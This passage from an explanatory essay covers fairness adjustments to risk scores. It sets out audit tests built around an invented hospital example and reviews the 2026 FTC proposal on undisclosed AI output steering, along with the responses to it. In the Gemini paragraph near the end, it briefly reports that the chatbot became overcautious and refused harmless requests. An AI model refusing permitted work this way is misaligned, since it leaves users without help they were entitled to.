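On either fairness measure, then, at most about a quarter of runs can have improved both fairness and predictive performance. The most striking success was a combination that raised a decision tree's AUC from 0.653 to 0.757 and cut its equalised-odds gap from 100 points to 31. But a random forest with no fairness method had an AUC of 0.824 and a gap of 6 points, so choosing a better model would have achieved more. Some of the gaps are unreliable, because Souligne and colleagues compared groups defined by race and gender combined, and small groups give noisy estimates.

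These figures show that a developer can't assume a fairness method will correct an error nobody has identified. They don't contradict Blum and Stangl, whose result applies to particular errors in groups with equal true rates.

### Fixing the measurement instead

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that developers generally shouldn't impose equal error rates. When the groups' true risks differ, accurate scores and a single cut-off produce unequal error rates, such as the 75% and 50% in the lending example, so unequal rates aren't evidence of a faulty model. Equalising them usually means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of another as low-risk, which can harm both groups.

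They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then, in most cases, applying the same cut-off to everyone. Where the data are faulty, developers should choose a more reliably recorded outcome, make the training data representative, and let the model treat groups differently if the same information predicts different levels of risk in each. For example, women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men.

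Calibration isn't enough either. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default equally often within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated for both groups, but the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

This advice is persuasive when a better measurement is available, as it was for the cost label. Developers can then see which people the records got wrong, whereas a constraint relies on an assumption about whole groups. But Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that there is no easy solution when arrests and convictions are the only records. Blum and Stangl's approach could help there if good evidence showed that two groups commit an offence equally often, even if nobody could tell which individual records were wrong.

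### Redistribution and insurance

A constraint can also be a deliberate way to distribute opportunities. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a bank might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, though they doubt that equal error rates are a good way to achieve such goals. Group-specific cut-offs may also face legal challenges. A legislature that wants equal access to credit can still choose equal selection rates as an openly value-imposing adjustment.

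Whether the constraint helps the intended group is a factual question. Baumann finds that constraints meant to improve fairness can leave some subgroups significantly worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how loans affect borrowers' later credit scores, and finds that requiring either equal selection rates or equal true-positive rates can raise or lower a disadvantaged group's average score.

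Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to lose 10 points, so lending to such people to equalise selection rates would make them worse off on average. If the lender has underestimated their chance of repaying and it is actually 70%, they can expect to gain 5 points. Liu, Dean and colleagues find that fairness constraints cause harm in fewer situations when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

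This supports using a constraint to guard against unmeasured errors. Suppose a lender doesn't know whether B has 200 or 300 qualified people and must choose between accepting the best 200 and the best 300. Accepting 300 gains 100 qualified customers if B has 300, and takes on 100 unqualified ones if B has 200. If rejecting a qualified person is three times as bad as accepting an unqualified one, accepting 300 is better whenever the chance that B has 300 exceeds 25%. The factor of three is partly a value judgement.

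Insurance of this kind can also produce the missing evidence. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that a firm never discovers its mistake when it rejects a qualified person. If the lender accepts 300 people from B, their repayments will show how many of the extra 100 were qualified, and the lender can then adjust the cut-off to match.

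## Reaching a verdict: tests an auditor can run

An auditor usually has to judge an adjustment before there is outcome evidence, such as the repayments that show a lender whether it was right to accept extra applicants. The best substitute is a validation sample, a set of people whose true values someone has measured with a reference standard. The five tests below, applied to one invented example, combine methods from epidemiology, measurement research and recent work on label errors, but they are not an established standard.

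Suppose a hospital buys software that uses medical records to score, from 0 to 100, how ill each patient currently is with chronic disease. Nurses call everyone who scores 60 or more. The vendor adds 6 points to the score of every member of group B, arguing that doctors record B's illnesses less completely than A's. An auditor arranges full examinations, scored on the same scale, for 400 members of each group. The examination results average 4 points higher than the unadjusted scores in group B (95% interval 3 to 5) and 0.4 points higher in group A (95% interval −0.6 to 1.4).

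### Five tests

The auditor can first check whether the adjustment reduces error in each group it affects. The interval of 3 to 5 implies that individual errors in B have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The table shows what happens when the vendor adds different amounts, with typical error measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| Points added to B's scores | Average error in B | Typical error in B |
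|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 too low | 11.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 2 too high | 10.4 |
| 8 | 4 too high | 11.0 |

The vendor's 6-point addition passes because it shrinks B's average error from 4 points to 2. But any addition of less than 8 points would also pass, so a fall in error doesn't show that the whole adjustment is a correction. The typical error hardly changes whatever the vendor adds, since a constant can't fix errors that differ from person to person. The auditor should also consider A, even though its scores stay the same. If the nurses can call only a fixed number of patients, B's surplus of 2 points takes some calls away from members of A who are just as ill.

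Checking only the gap between the groups isn't enough, as the oximeter readings showed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) also finds that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness.

Next, the auditor compares the size of the adjustment with the measured error. The best estimate of the error is 4 points, so about 2 of the vendor's 6 points lack support. Even if the true error were 5, the top of the interval, 1 point would remain unexplained, and the vendor would need a reason for choosing that value. The comparison needs a large enough sample, because with 25 people instead of 400, the interval would run from 0 to 8 and the auditor couldn't tell whether 6 points was too much. Even a precise mismatch shows only that this measurement doesn't justify the extra 2 points, not that they are wrong.

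The same comparison suggests leaving A's scores alone, since the interval for A includes zero. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) proves that applying a standard sample-based correction to an already adequate proxy increases its expected error, because the correction adds the sample's random error.

A vendor that cares about accuracy should also correct errors that put the other group at a disadvantage. Suppose the vendor knows that its separate tool for surgical patients scores group A 3 points too low, with an interval of 2 to 4, but hasn't corrected it. The 4-point correction for B is still just as accurate, but leaving A's error in place suggests that the vendor chooses which errors to fix according to whom they harm. The vendor should disclose and defend that choice. An auditor who knows of only one error can't make this comparison, but can still ask the vendor to write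 down a general rule, such as correcting any group's average error above 2 points when the interval excludes zero, and to look equally hard for errors in every group.

An auditor can also ask whether the adjustment would disappear if measurement were perfect. If the hospital examined every patient and used the results as the scores, B's scores would contain no error to correct, and the 4 points should disappear. If the vendor would still add 2 points because hospitals neglected B for decades, those 2 points are value-imposing. But the vendor might call them a safety margin in case the examinations missed some illness. A safety margin would also disappear under perfect measurement, yet its size depends on how much worse the vendor thinks it is to overlook a sick patient than to make an unnecessary call. Every accuracy-restoring correction should pass this test, but some adjustments that pass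 it still rest partly on values.

This test is a thought experiment, so its result depends on the vendor's honesty. The hospital can make it more concrete by requiring the vendor to re-estimate the adjustment whenever record-keeping improves, since a correction should then shrink.

Finally, the auditor checks whether measuring the cause of the error makes the group term unnecessary, as cystatin C did for race in estimates of kidney function. Suppose half of the 400 people from B have no regular doctor. Their scores are 8 points too low on average, while the other half's scores are right. Adding 4 points to everyone in B leaves the first half 4 points too low on average and the second 4 points too high. Adding 8 points to anyone without a regular doctor removes the average error in both halves, and the vendor no longer needs to know who belongs to B.

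The new rule would also apply to members of A without a regular doctor, but the sample from A includes only 20 of them. If their scores are also 8 points too low on average, the interval runs from about 4 to 12, so the hospital should examine more of them before relying on the rule. If B's scores were still too low after this change, the remaining gap would have another cause. Even if the gap closed, having no regular doctor might only be correlated with the real cause, such as living far from a clinic.

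### Whom to include in the validation sample

The 400 people must represent the population the auditor wrote down alongside the target. Darmon and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe what can happen otherwise. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts on a messaging platform to find scammers, but most came from a queue that over-represented suspicious accounts. In the queue, 31.9% of accounts were scams. After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%. (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality but kept their relative sizes.)

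They also tested three cheaper substitutes for expert review. These had seemed to work on the queue, but after reweighting, the best of them found less than a third of the scam accounts. The usual correction, which compares a substitute with the expert labels, assumes that the labelled accounts represent the platform. As a result, it put scam prevalence at 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted estimate of 3.0%. The weights were so uneven that the researchers did not treat even that estimate as ground truth. An auditor should therefore check which accounts are in the sample before calculating any correction.

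The sample must include people the score has classified as healthy. Suppose 20% of B's members score 60 or more before the adjustment and their scores are right on average, while the other 80% have scores that are 5 points too low. An auditor who examined only patients with high scores would find no error and reject the whole correction. The sample of 400 should contain 80 people from above the cut-off and 320 from below it. If the auditor instead examined 200 from each side, the plain average would be 2.5 points, and the auditor would have to weight each side by its share of B:

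average error = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 points

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how checking only the cases a model flags can mislead an auditor. A language model was used to flag remote jobs among 35,618 job advertisements. About 95% of its flags were correct according to the text, so an auditor who read only flagged advertisements would have approved the model. Yet it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it found, largely because better-paid jobs had longer advertisements that mentioned remote work only once. As a result, the estimated pay difference between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low, and labelling more advertisements with the same model would not have corrected it.

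Medical researchers often don't check apparent negatives either. *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* rated all 40 of its studies at high risk of bias, partly because nobody did confirmatory tests on the babies who screened negative.

Checking apparent negatives takes a lot of work because most of them really are negative. If an auditor checks n of them and finds no missed cases, a common rule puts the upper limit on the share missed at about 3/n. In Farahat's data, 28,500 advertisements had neither a flag nor a remote-work keyword. Readers checked 336 of these and found no remote jobs, so by this rule at most about 0.9% were remote.

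### Where to look next

A pilot can show where further checks would be most useful. Farahat recommends making the number of checks in each part of the population proportional to its size multiplied by how much the errors vary there. In the example, the auditor would check more people below the cut-off because there are four times as many of them, and would check even more if their errors also varied more.

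In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) choose each record to check based on what earlier checks found. They used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where companies pay landowners for biodiversity. Errors in the species labels inflated a diversity score by 65%, from 4.94 to 8.16. The kind of error matters more than the number of errors, since mistaking a cow for a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common species may change little. Likewise, a 3-point error matters more for a patient who scores 58 than for one who scores 20.

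Their method typically needed 603 expert reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. Every unchecked record kept some chance of selection, and the researchers used weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Their intervals also remain valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. Ordinary intervals lose this guarantee if the auditor keeps recalculating them and stops as soon as the result looks favourable.

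### Blinding and unclear cases

The clinicians who examine the patients shouldn't know the scores or the size of the vendor's adjustment. Farahat first judged which jobs were remote with the salaries visible, then re-read 200 of the advertisements with the salaries hidden. The judgements tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible, though the sample was small, so the difference is only suggestive. Hiding information can also remove evidence. An early version of the method deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6–12% of advertisements this also deleted the statement that the job was remote.

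Two people should judge each case independently, using a rule written in advance. In Farahat's study, a person and a language model agreed on only 67–73% of advertisements before they applied a common rule to the disagreements. Most of the disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote.

When a case stays unclear, the auditor should record it as undetermined and calculate the result under each plausible answer. Suppose 20 of the 400 patients left before the end of the examination, and the auditor knows only that their scores are between 0 and 12 points too low. If the other 380 scores average 4 points too low, the average for all 400 is between 3.8 and 4.4 points too low, so the verdict doesn't change.

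### Small groups

A sample large enough for B as a whole may be too small for its subgroups. If only 16 of the 400 people are over 80, the interval for their average error extends about 5 points either way.

Comparing error rates takes even more people. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), audits with 8,000 people in each group detected a true gap of 5 percentage points 73% of the time. The median subgroup in its clinical benchmark had only 308 patients. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that only 57 of 156 clinical subgroups were large enough for its comparison.

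*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a test that detected the same built-in gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a gap as unresolved if the test can't confirm it. An auditor can then collect more data, combine similar subgroups, or examine how the system makes decisions and which features it uses.

### Choosing the estimand

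The auditor also has to decide in advance whose average error matters. A flat addition of 6 points changes who gets a call only among members of B whose unadjusted score is at least 54 but below 60. If their scores are 6 points too low on average, the vendor's adjustment is the right size for them, even though it is too large for B as a whole. The choice depends on how the hospital uses the score. People near the cut-off matter most if the score only determines who gets a call, but the average across B is the better choice if nurses also use the score to plan care for everyone. The sample might include only 40 people near the cut-off, giving an interval of about 3 points either way, so the auditor would need to examine more of them.

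The choice can change the answer. In Farahat's corrected data, remote jobs paid about 13% more than similar jobs that weren't remote. Averaged over the kinds of jobs that weren't remote, the gap was about 23%. Both figures are correct, but only the second is relevant to someone asking what might happen if those jobs became remote, and only if the comparison captures cause and effect.

### How an audit can fail

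A reference standard may have the same bias as the score. Suppose the examining clinicians ask patients about past diagnoses, and members of B have had fewer of their illnesses diagnosed. If the examinations understate B's illness by 3 points, the unadjusted scores are actually 7 points too low. The vendor's 6-point adjustment would then be slightly too small, although it appears too large in the audit.

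*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) evaluated a model that outlines breast tumours on scans. The model's performance gap between age groups was 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1 when measured against experts' outlines, and 0.056 when measured against outlines drawn by software.

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) reports a different distortion in scans of the neck. The researchers compared the same 76 predictions with experts' outlines and with outlines from a similar model. With the experts' outlines as the reference, none of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference between groups. With the model's outlines, 11 did, even though the largest gap between age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6 on a 100-point scale. The two models made similar mistakes, so the scores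 varied much less and even a trivial gap became statistically significant. The researchers advise auditors to report the size of a gap as well as its significance, and to be suspicious of a reference that agrees with the model much more closely than experts do.

A vendor can also choose the target after seeing the result. If the examinations show an error of 4 points, the vendor might say the score was always meant to predict illness in five years, for which B's scores are 6 points too low. The auditor should still judge the adjustment against the earlier target. The same can happen with smaller choices, such as cut-offs. *Kidney injury molecule 1 in the early detection of acute kidney injury*, a review of 41 diagnostic studies, lists choosing cut-offs after the results among the common sources of bias. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021)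 recommends documenting the choices behind any comparison between groups, because some of them affect the result.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from inferring quantities from data, from specification error, which comes from the auditor describing a fair outcome incorrectly. Specification error remains "whatever the data", so a larger sample can't fix it.

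Testing accuracy against the disputed label can also mislead the auditor, as in the earlier examples with faulty labels. If the auditor compares the vendor's scores with recorded diagnoses, the unadjusted ones will look right and the adjusted ones will look 6 points too high.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes also checking in such cases whether a model predicts acceptable measures of the target better than it predicts something it shouldn't track, such as race. In an admissions example, a model passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, because the check can miss a real difference, and a pass covers only the one unwanted quantity tested.

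Finally, the vendor may give the auditor only the final scores. The auditor can still compare them with the examinations and find that B's scores are 2 points too high. But an unadjusted model that overestimated B's illness by 2 points would produce the same result, so the auditor can't split the adjustment into its parts. If the vendor accepts test records, the auditor can find the 6 points by submitting two records that differ only in group membership. The auditor still has to find the vendor's reason in documents or interviews.

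Access to the training data helps, but it doesn't replace a reference standard. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, which measures signs of label bias, underrepresentation and proxies without outside data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes a similar audit that detected errors concentrated in one group, but cautions that its measures indicate possible bias, not its true amount. An auditor can use such methods to decide where to collect better measurements.

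### The verdict and its record

The tests can lead to five verdicts.

| Verdict | When to give it | What the vendor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-restoring correction | The adjustment reduces error, matches the measured error in size, and would vanish under perfect measurement | Keep it, and re-estimate it when the data change |
| Value-imposing adjustment | The vendor justifies it by a view of what the score should predict, equalise or favour | State the reason and who approved it |
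| Mixed adjustment | Measured error supports only part of it, and the rest needs a reason of another kind | Keep the supported part, and justify or remove the rest |
| Failed correction | The vendor's only reason is accuracy, and the evidence contradicts it | Remove it |
| Undetermined | The sample is too small, the reference standard is doubtful, or the vendor withholds what the auditor needs | Supply the missing evidence, and tell users that the question is open |

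The vendor's 6-point adjustment is mixed. The examinations support about 4 points as a correction, and the vendor must justify the other 2 or remove them. If the vendor considers an overlooked patient worse than an unnecessary call, the hospital can accept the extra points as a policy. Nurses should then know that the score deliberately overstates B's illness by about 2 points.

An auditor should not count an undetermined verdict as a pass or a failure. If the hospital had examined only 25 people, the auditor should report the interval of 0 to 8 and how many more examinations would settle the question. The hospital may still have to choose what to do in the meantime, and that choice depends partly on which mistake it considers worse.

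A second auditor should be able to check the verdict from a short record:

| Entry | Record for the 6-point adjustment |
|---|---|
| Target and population | Current severity of chronic illness in all adult patients |
| Estimand | Average error across all members of B, chosen before the examinations |
| Reference standard | Full examination by two clinicians working independently, who hadn't seen the scores |
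| Sample | 400 from B (80 above the cut-off, 320 below) and 400 from A, all selected at random |
| Result | B's unadjusted scores are 4 points too low (3 to 5), and A's are 0.4 too low (−0.6 to 1.4) |
| Treatment of other errors | The vendor left a 3-point error against A in its surgical tool |
| Cause | Having no regular doctor accounts for B's average error, but only 20 such people from A were in the sample |
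| Verdict | Mixed: about 4 points are a correction, and about 2 need a stated reason or removal |
| What would change it | Evidence that the examinations also understate B's illness |

The auditor should keep the 800 pairs of scores and examination results, the code that selected the patients, a dated copy of the plan, and a record of the software and hardware that produced the scores. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran the same language model with ordinary and less precise arithmetic to classify people by employment status. The less precise version selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which turned a failure into a pass under a 5-point limit.

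At the cut-offs Zhang and Chu had fixed in advance, pass-or-fail verdicts changed only where the sampling interval already included the limit. They recommend that auditors specify the acceptable computing set-ups, groups, weights and tests before scoring anyone, and report how the verdict varies across those set-ups separately from the sampling uncertainty. A second auditor who gets a different answer can then check the record to see whether a different computer could explain it.

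## What has to be disclosed: the legal dispute over accuracy and steering

A hospital can insist that a vendor explain why it adds 2 unsupported points to one group's scores. Federal regulators have proposed treating some undisclosed adjustments as deception, so there is now a dispute over whether US law also requires the vendor to tell users.

### The executive order and the FTC's proposal

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces US consumer-protection law, to address state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". According to Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as one that could "force AI models to produce false results".

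The FTC (2026) announced its response in July 2026 after a 2-0 vote. The response relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A company breaks this rule if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter that affects the consumer's decisions.

The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue the objective they give it. A company that secretly steers outputs towards a different objective is likely to be deceiving them, whatever its motive. The law firm Steptoe quotes the FTC's example of a company that trains a model to correct what its developers believe are "historical injustices" when the model answers a factual question.

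The company can avoid deception by disclosing the other objective. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

The FTC doesn't count hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make, as deception if they result from technical limits. But a company could still deceive people about how often hallucinations occur.

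Colorado's 2024 law required AI companies to avoid outputs that might have a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantage one group more than another, even unintentionally. The legislature replaced it in May 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and that the FTC thinks it "poses many of the same concerns". Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the FTC objects that AI companies could be liable for discrimination resulting from their customers' use of a system. A company might quietly alter accurate outputs to avoid that liability. The FTC argues that complying with state law would be no defence, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

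The revised law also faces uncertainty in court. The AI company xAI sued over the original version in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. PPC Land reports that a federal judge then stopped Colorado's attorney general from enforcing that law, or any law amending it, until the state finishes writing its rules and the court decides the case.

As of 31 August 2026, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, with no effective date. Even a final statement would create no new legal duties. The FTC would be telling companies how it intends to apply existing law, and courts would decide whether the FTC is right.

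### Does removing bias reduce accuracy?

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) replied on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's. They argue that no AI output is neutral, because developers choose the training data and then shape the model's behaviour. They say responsible companies correct biases in their data to make their products more accurate. They add that companies also stop their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction and adjust outputs to comply with discrimination law. The attorneys general maintain that none of these changes makes a model less accurate, and that consumers expect products to obey the law.

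The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), which represents low-income consumers, agrees, writing that debiasing "makes systems more accurate, not less". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

Each side uses selective examples. The FTC warns about companies that sacrifice accuracy for equity, while its critics describe companies that correct faulty data, and both happen. Adding race to the colorectal cancer model made its predictions more accurate in both groups. But reweighing correct labels made models miss more cases in a minority, and removing race from the kidney equation made estimates less accurate for patients who aren't Black.

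Complying with discrimination law can reduce accuracy, contrary to what the attorneys general claim. In 2011 the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even where sex helped to predict claims. The rule may be justified, but an insurer that follows it predicts some customers' claims less accurately.

The FTC's general test is more useful than its examples. It compares what a system is built to do with what its users expect, much as an auditor judges an adjustment against the target users already relied on. Under this test, basing the care-management score on illness instead of cost would not count as harmful steering, and the original cost-based score looks more suspect.

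*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) argues that the FTC should apply its principle to every undisclosed objective. Sayyed, a former FTC official, supports parts of the proposal, including its treatment of hallucinations, but notes that its examples of steering concern equity, historical injustice and left-wing ideology. The FTC exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect. Users may want those exemptions, but when a system secretly refuses a request, the user also doesn't get what they asked for.

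The exemption for hallucinations raises a related problem. The attorneys general warn that developers may eventually be able to prevent most hallucinations, so leaving them in place would become a design choice. The same applies to measurement errors. Suppose a vendor knows that its scores are 4 points too low for one group. If the FTC treats that error as a technical limit, the vendor may face less legal risk by leaving it alone than by correcting it.

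### What consumers expect

The FTC's case depends on what consumers believe, but its evidence is thin. The FTC cites a news article about research by Anthropic, an AI company, in which 91% of users didn't fact-check the output. NCLC replies that the researchers could observe only 11 of the 24 kinds of careful behaviour they had identified. They would have missed a user who tested a program or showed a draft to a colleague. NCLC also cites a 2026 poll in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

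Neither figure settles the question. As Sayyed notes, people who rely on an answer may still expect the system to balance accuracy against safety, law and tone. The poll measures general trust, not beliefs about what companies train their systems to do. Researchers would get better evidence by showing people a product's advertising, describing a specific adjustment, and asking whether they had expected it and whether it would change how they use the product.

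Sayyed also thinks the argument about state law defeats itself. If disclosure prevents deception, a company can obey both Colorado's law and the federal one by adjusting its outputs to comply with Colorado's and telling users that it has done so. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might answer that state laws still obstruct the federal one by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully. The FTC would need to show that this happens, and the civil-liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF observe that it hasn't identified any state law that requires deception.

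### When a request has no single correct answer

The dispute is harder to resolve for systems that generate text and images. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that accuracy is clear for a medical classifier with reliable labels but becomes "incoherent" for a language model's behaviour as a whole. A wedding speech or a model's general way of answering questions can't be right or wrong in the way a statement about a date can.

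There is also no untouched version of the model to restore. Developers first train a language model to predict text, so it is accurate in a narrow technical sense if its predictions match the patterns in its training data. That data can contain common falsehoods. Developers then train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. They often do this by asking people which answers they prefer, which brings in those people's values.

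But some outputs of a generator can still be tested. Suppose 12% of a country's nurses are men, and an image generator draws men in only 2% of its pictures of nurses. No single picture is wrong, but if a user asks for a set that reflects the country's nurses, raising the share from 2% to 12% corrects an error. Raising it further, to 50%, needs a different reason, such as encouraging boys to consider nursing. If the user asks only for "a nurse", there is no stated target, so the developer has to choose a default, even if that means leaving the share at 2%.

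Google had tuned the image generator in its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people, which is a sensible default for a picture of someone walking a dog. But in February 2024, when users asked for German soldiers from 1943, some of the pictures showed Black and Asian soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

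The distinction Wang, Phan and colleagues draw between factual and value-based questions would have helped to catch the first mistake. Their 2025 test suite has about 16,000 questions and covers the two kinds separately. It checks whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should and avoids doing so when it shouldn't. Their results for ten models suggest that some common methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising real differences. An auditor can use the factual questions to measure accuracy. The value-based questions measure how closely a model's answers match the position the test's designers chose, so the designers need to state that position.

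Sayyed proposes a similar limit on the FTC's theory. The agency would pursue only claims it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. It would not judge whether advice about a marriage was the best possible.

The free-market Cato Institute criticises Colorado for pressing companies to change outputs that may be protected speech, and the FTC for making itself the judge of truth. A future commission with different politics could use the same power to favour different answers. Cato compares the proposal to punishing the *New York Times* because some readers think it doesn't live up to its motto, "all the news that's fit to print".

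The comparison fits an essay better than a credit score. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, notes that some uses of AI involve protected speech and others don't. A lender can check a predicted chance of repayment against what borrowers later do, and its customers have no obvious interest in getting an opinion from the model.

### Adjusting employment tests by race

US law already has a much stricter rule for one kind of adjustment. In the 1980s, many state employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Because Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than others, the US Employment Service encouraged within-group scoring, which replaced each applicant's score with a percentile rank among applicants of the same group.

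Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but their averages are one standard deviation apart. An applicant from the higher-scoring group with that group's average score gets a percentile of 50. An applicant from the other group with the same score gets 84. If the office refers everyone above 70, it refers only the second applicant.

*Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), a report by a National Research Council committee, examined the practice and found that the test predicted job performance only modestly. It did not find that the test underestimated Black workers. If anything, a single formula for everyone was more likely to overestimate their performance ratings, so within-group scoring did not correct a general error in the predictions.

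The committee still recommended adjusting scores because an imperfect test rejects a larger share of the capable applicants in a lower-scoring group, as the lender's calibrated score does. This is a serious reason to adjust scores, but it rests on a judgment about who should bear the test's mistakes.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Employers may not adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of an applicant's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even if they tell applicants they are doing so.

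The ban also covers corrections that would make scores more accurate. Suppose a test for warehouse jobs contains long reading passages that have nothing to do with the work and lower one ethnic group's scores by an average of 4 points. Adding 4 points to that group's scores would make them more accurate on average, but the employer can't do it. It would have to replace the passages for everyone, which would also help slow readers from other groups. The ban therefore encourages employers to fix the test, but if they can't find the cause of the error, they still can't adjust the group's scores. The ban may also apply to software that scores job applicants, if the score counts as an employment test.

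### Positive action in the EU

EU law permits positive action, which means giving members of a disadvantaged group an advantage to achieve equality in practice, but the Court of Justice interprets this permission strictly. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen, Germany, that automatically preferred equally qualified women for jobs in which women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each male candidate's circumstances and could choose him instead.

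This matters for fairness constraints because software usually applies them automatically. If every constraint counts as positive action, a developer that sets separate cut-offs for men and women may face the objection in *Kalanke*.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that many fairness interventions are ways to avoid discriminating rather than forms of positive action. They think it is a mistake to assume that the unadjusted system treats everyone neutrally and that any change must therefore favour somebody. If a hiring model gives women low scores because past managers underrated them, correcting those scores removes a disadvantage the model would otherwise impose.

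This argument is strongest for accuracy-restoring corrections, but it can also apply to adjustments that don't improve accuracy. Under EU law, an accurate prediction can lead to unlawful discrimination if an employer's use of it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify that use. Changing the system might then prevent discrimination without making any prediction more accurate. An auditor can report how much of an adjustment corrects a measured error, but a court would have to decide whether the rest is a legal duty, permitted positive action or unlawful preference.

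### What a truthful notice would say

The FTC and its critics are closer on disclosure than on anything else. US courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, so Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a carefully written law could require companies to publish a model's training sources or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They object to forcing a company to announce that it has put ideology before accuracy. Sayyed likewise proposes protecting companies that accurately and factually describe their system's objectives and limits.

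Steptoe suggests that a company could satisfy both the FTC and Colorado by telling users that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of their expectations of accuracy. That notice would be false for many adjustments. If a vendor corrected a 4-point error and told nurses that the change had reduced accuracy, the nurses might ignore a more accurate score. A notice saying "adjusted for fairness" would be no more helpful, because it wouldn't tell them whether the score still estimates illness.

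For the hospital score with 6 extra points, a truthful notice could read:

> This score estimates how ill a patient is now with chronic disease. We add 6 points for every patient in group B. When doctors examined 400 of these patients, the scores without the extra points were 4 points too low on average (95% interval 3 to 5). We add the other 2 or so points as a policy, because the hospital's clinical board considers an overlooked patient worse than an unnecessary call. These 2 points make the average score for group B too high. Because of them, nurses also call patients in group B whose original scores are at least 54 but below 56.

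The notice gives the target, the size of the whole adjustment, the evidence for the correction and the reason for the extra points beyond it. It also lists who approved the policy and which decisions it changes. It doesn't have to describe the extra points as ideological or as a measurement.

Nurses won't read the hospital's contract with the vendor, so they should see at least a short version of the notice next to the score, with the full notice one click away. Patients in both groups should be able to read the notice too, because a policy that gives some patients more calls may leave others waiting. The vendor should date the notice and revise it whenever it re-estimates the correction. If new examinations show that the scores are now only 1 point too low, the vendor can't keep adding 6 points under the old explanation.
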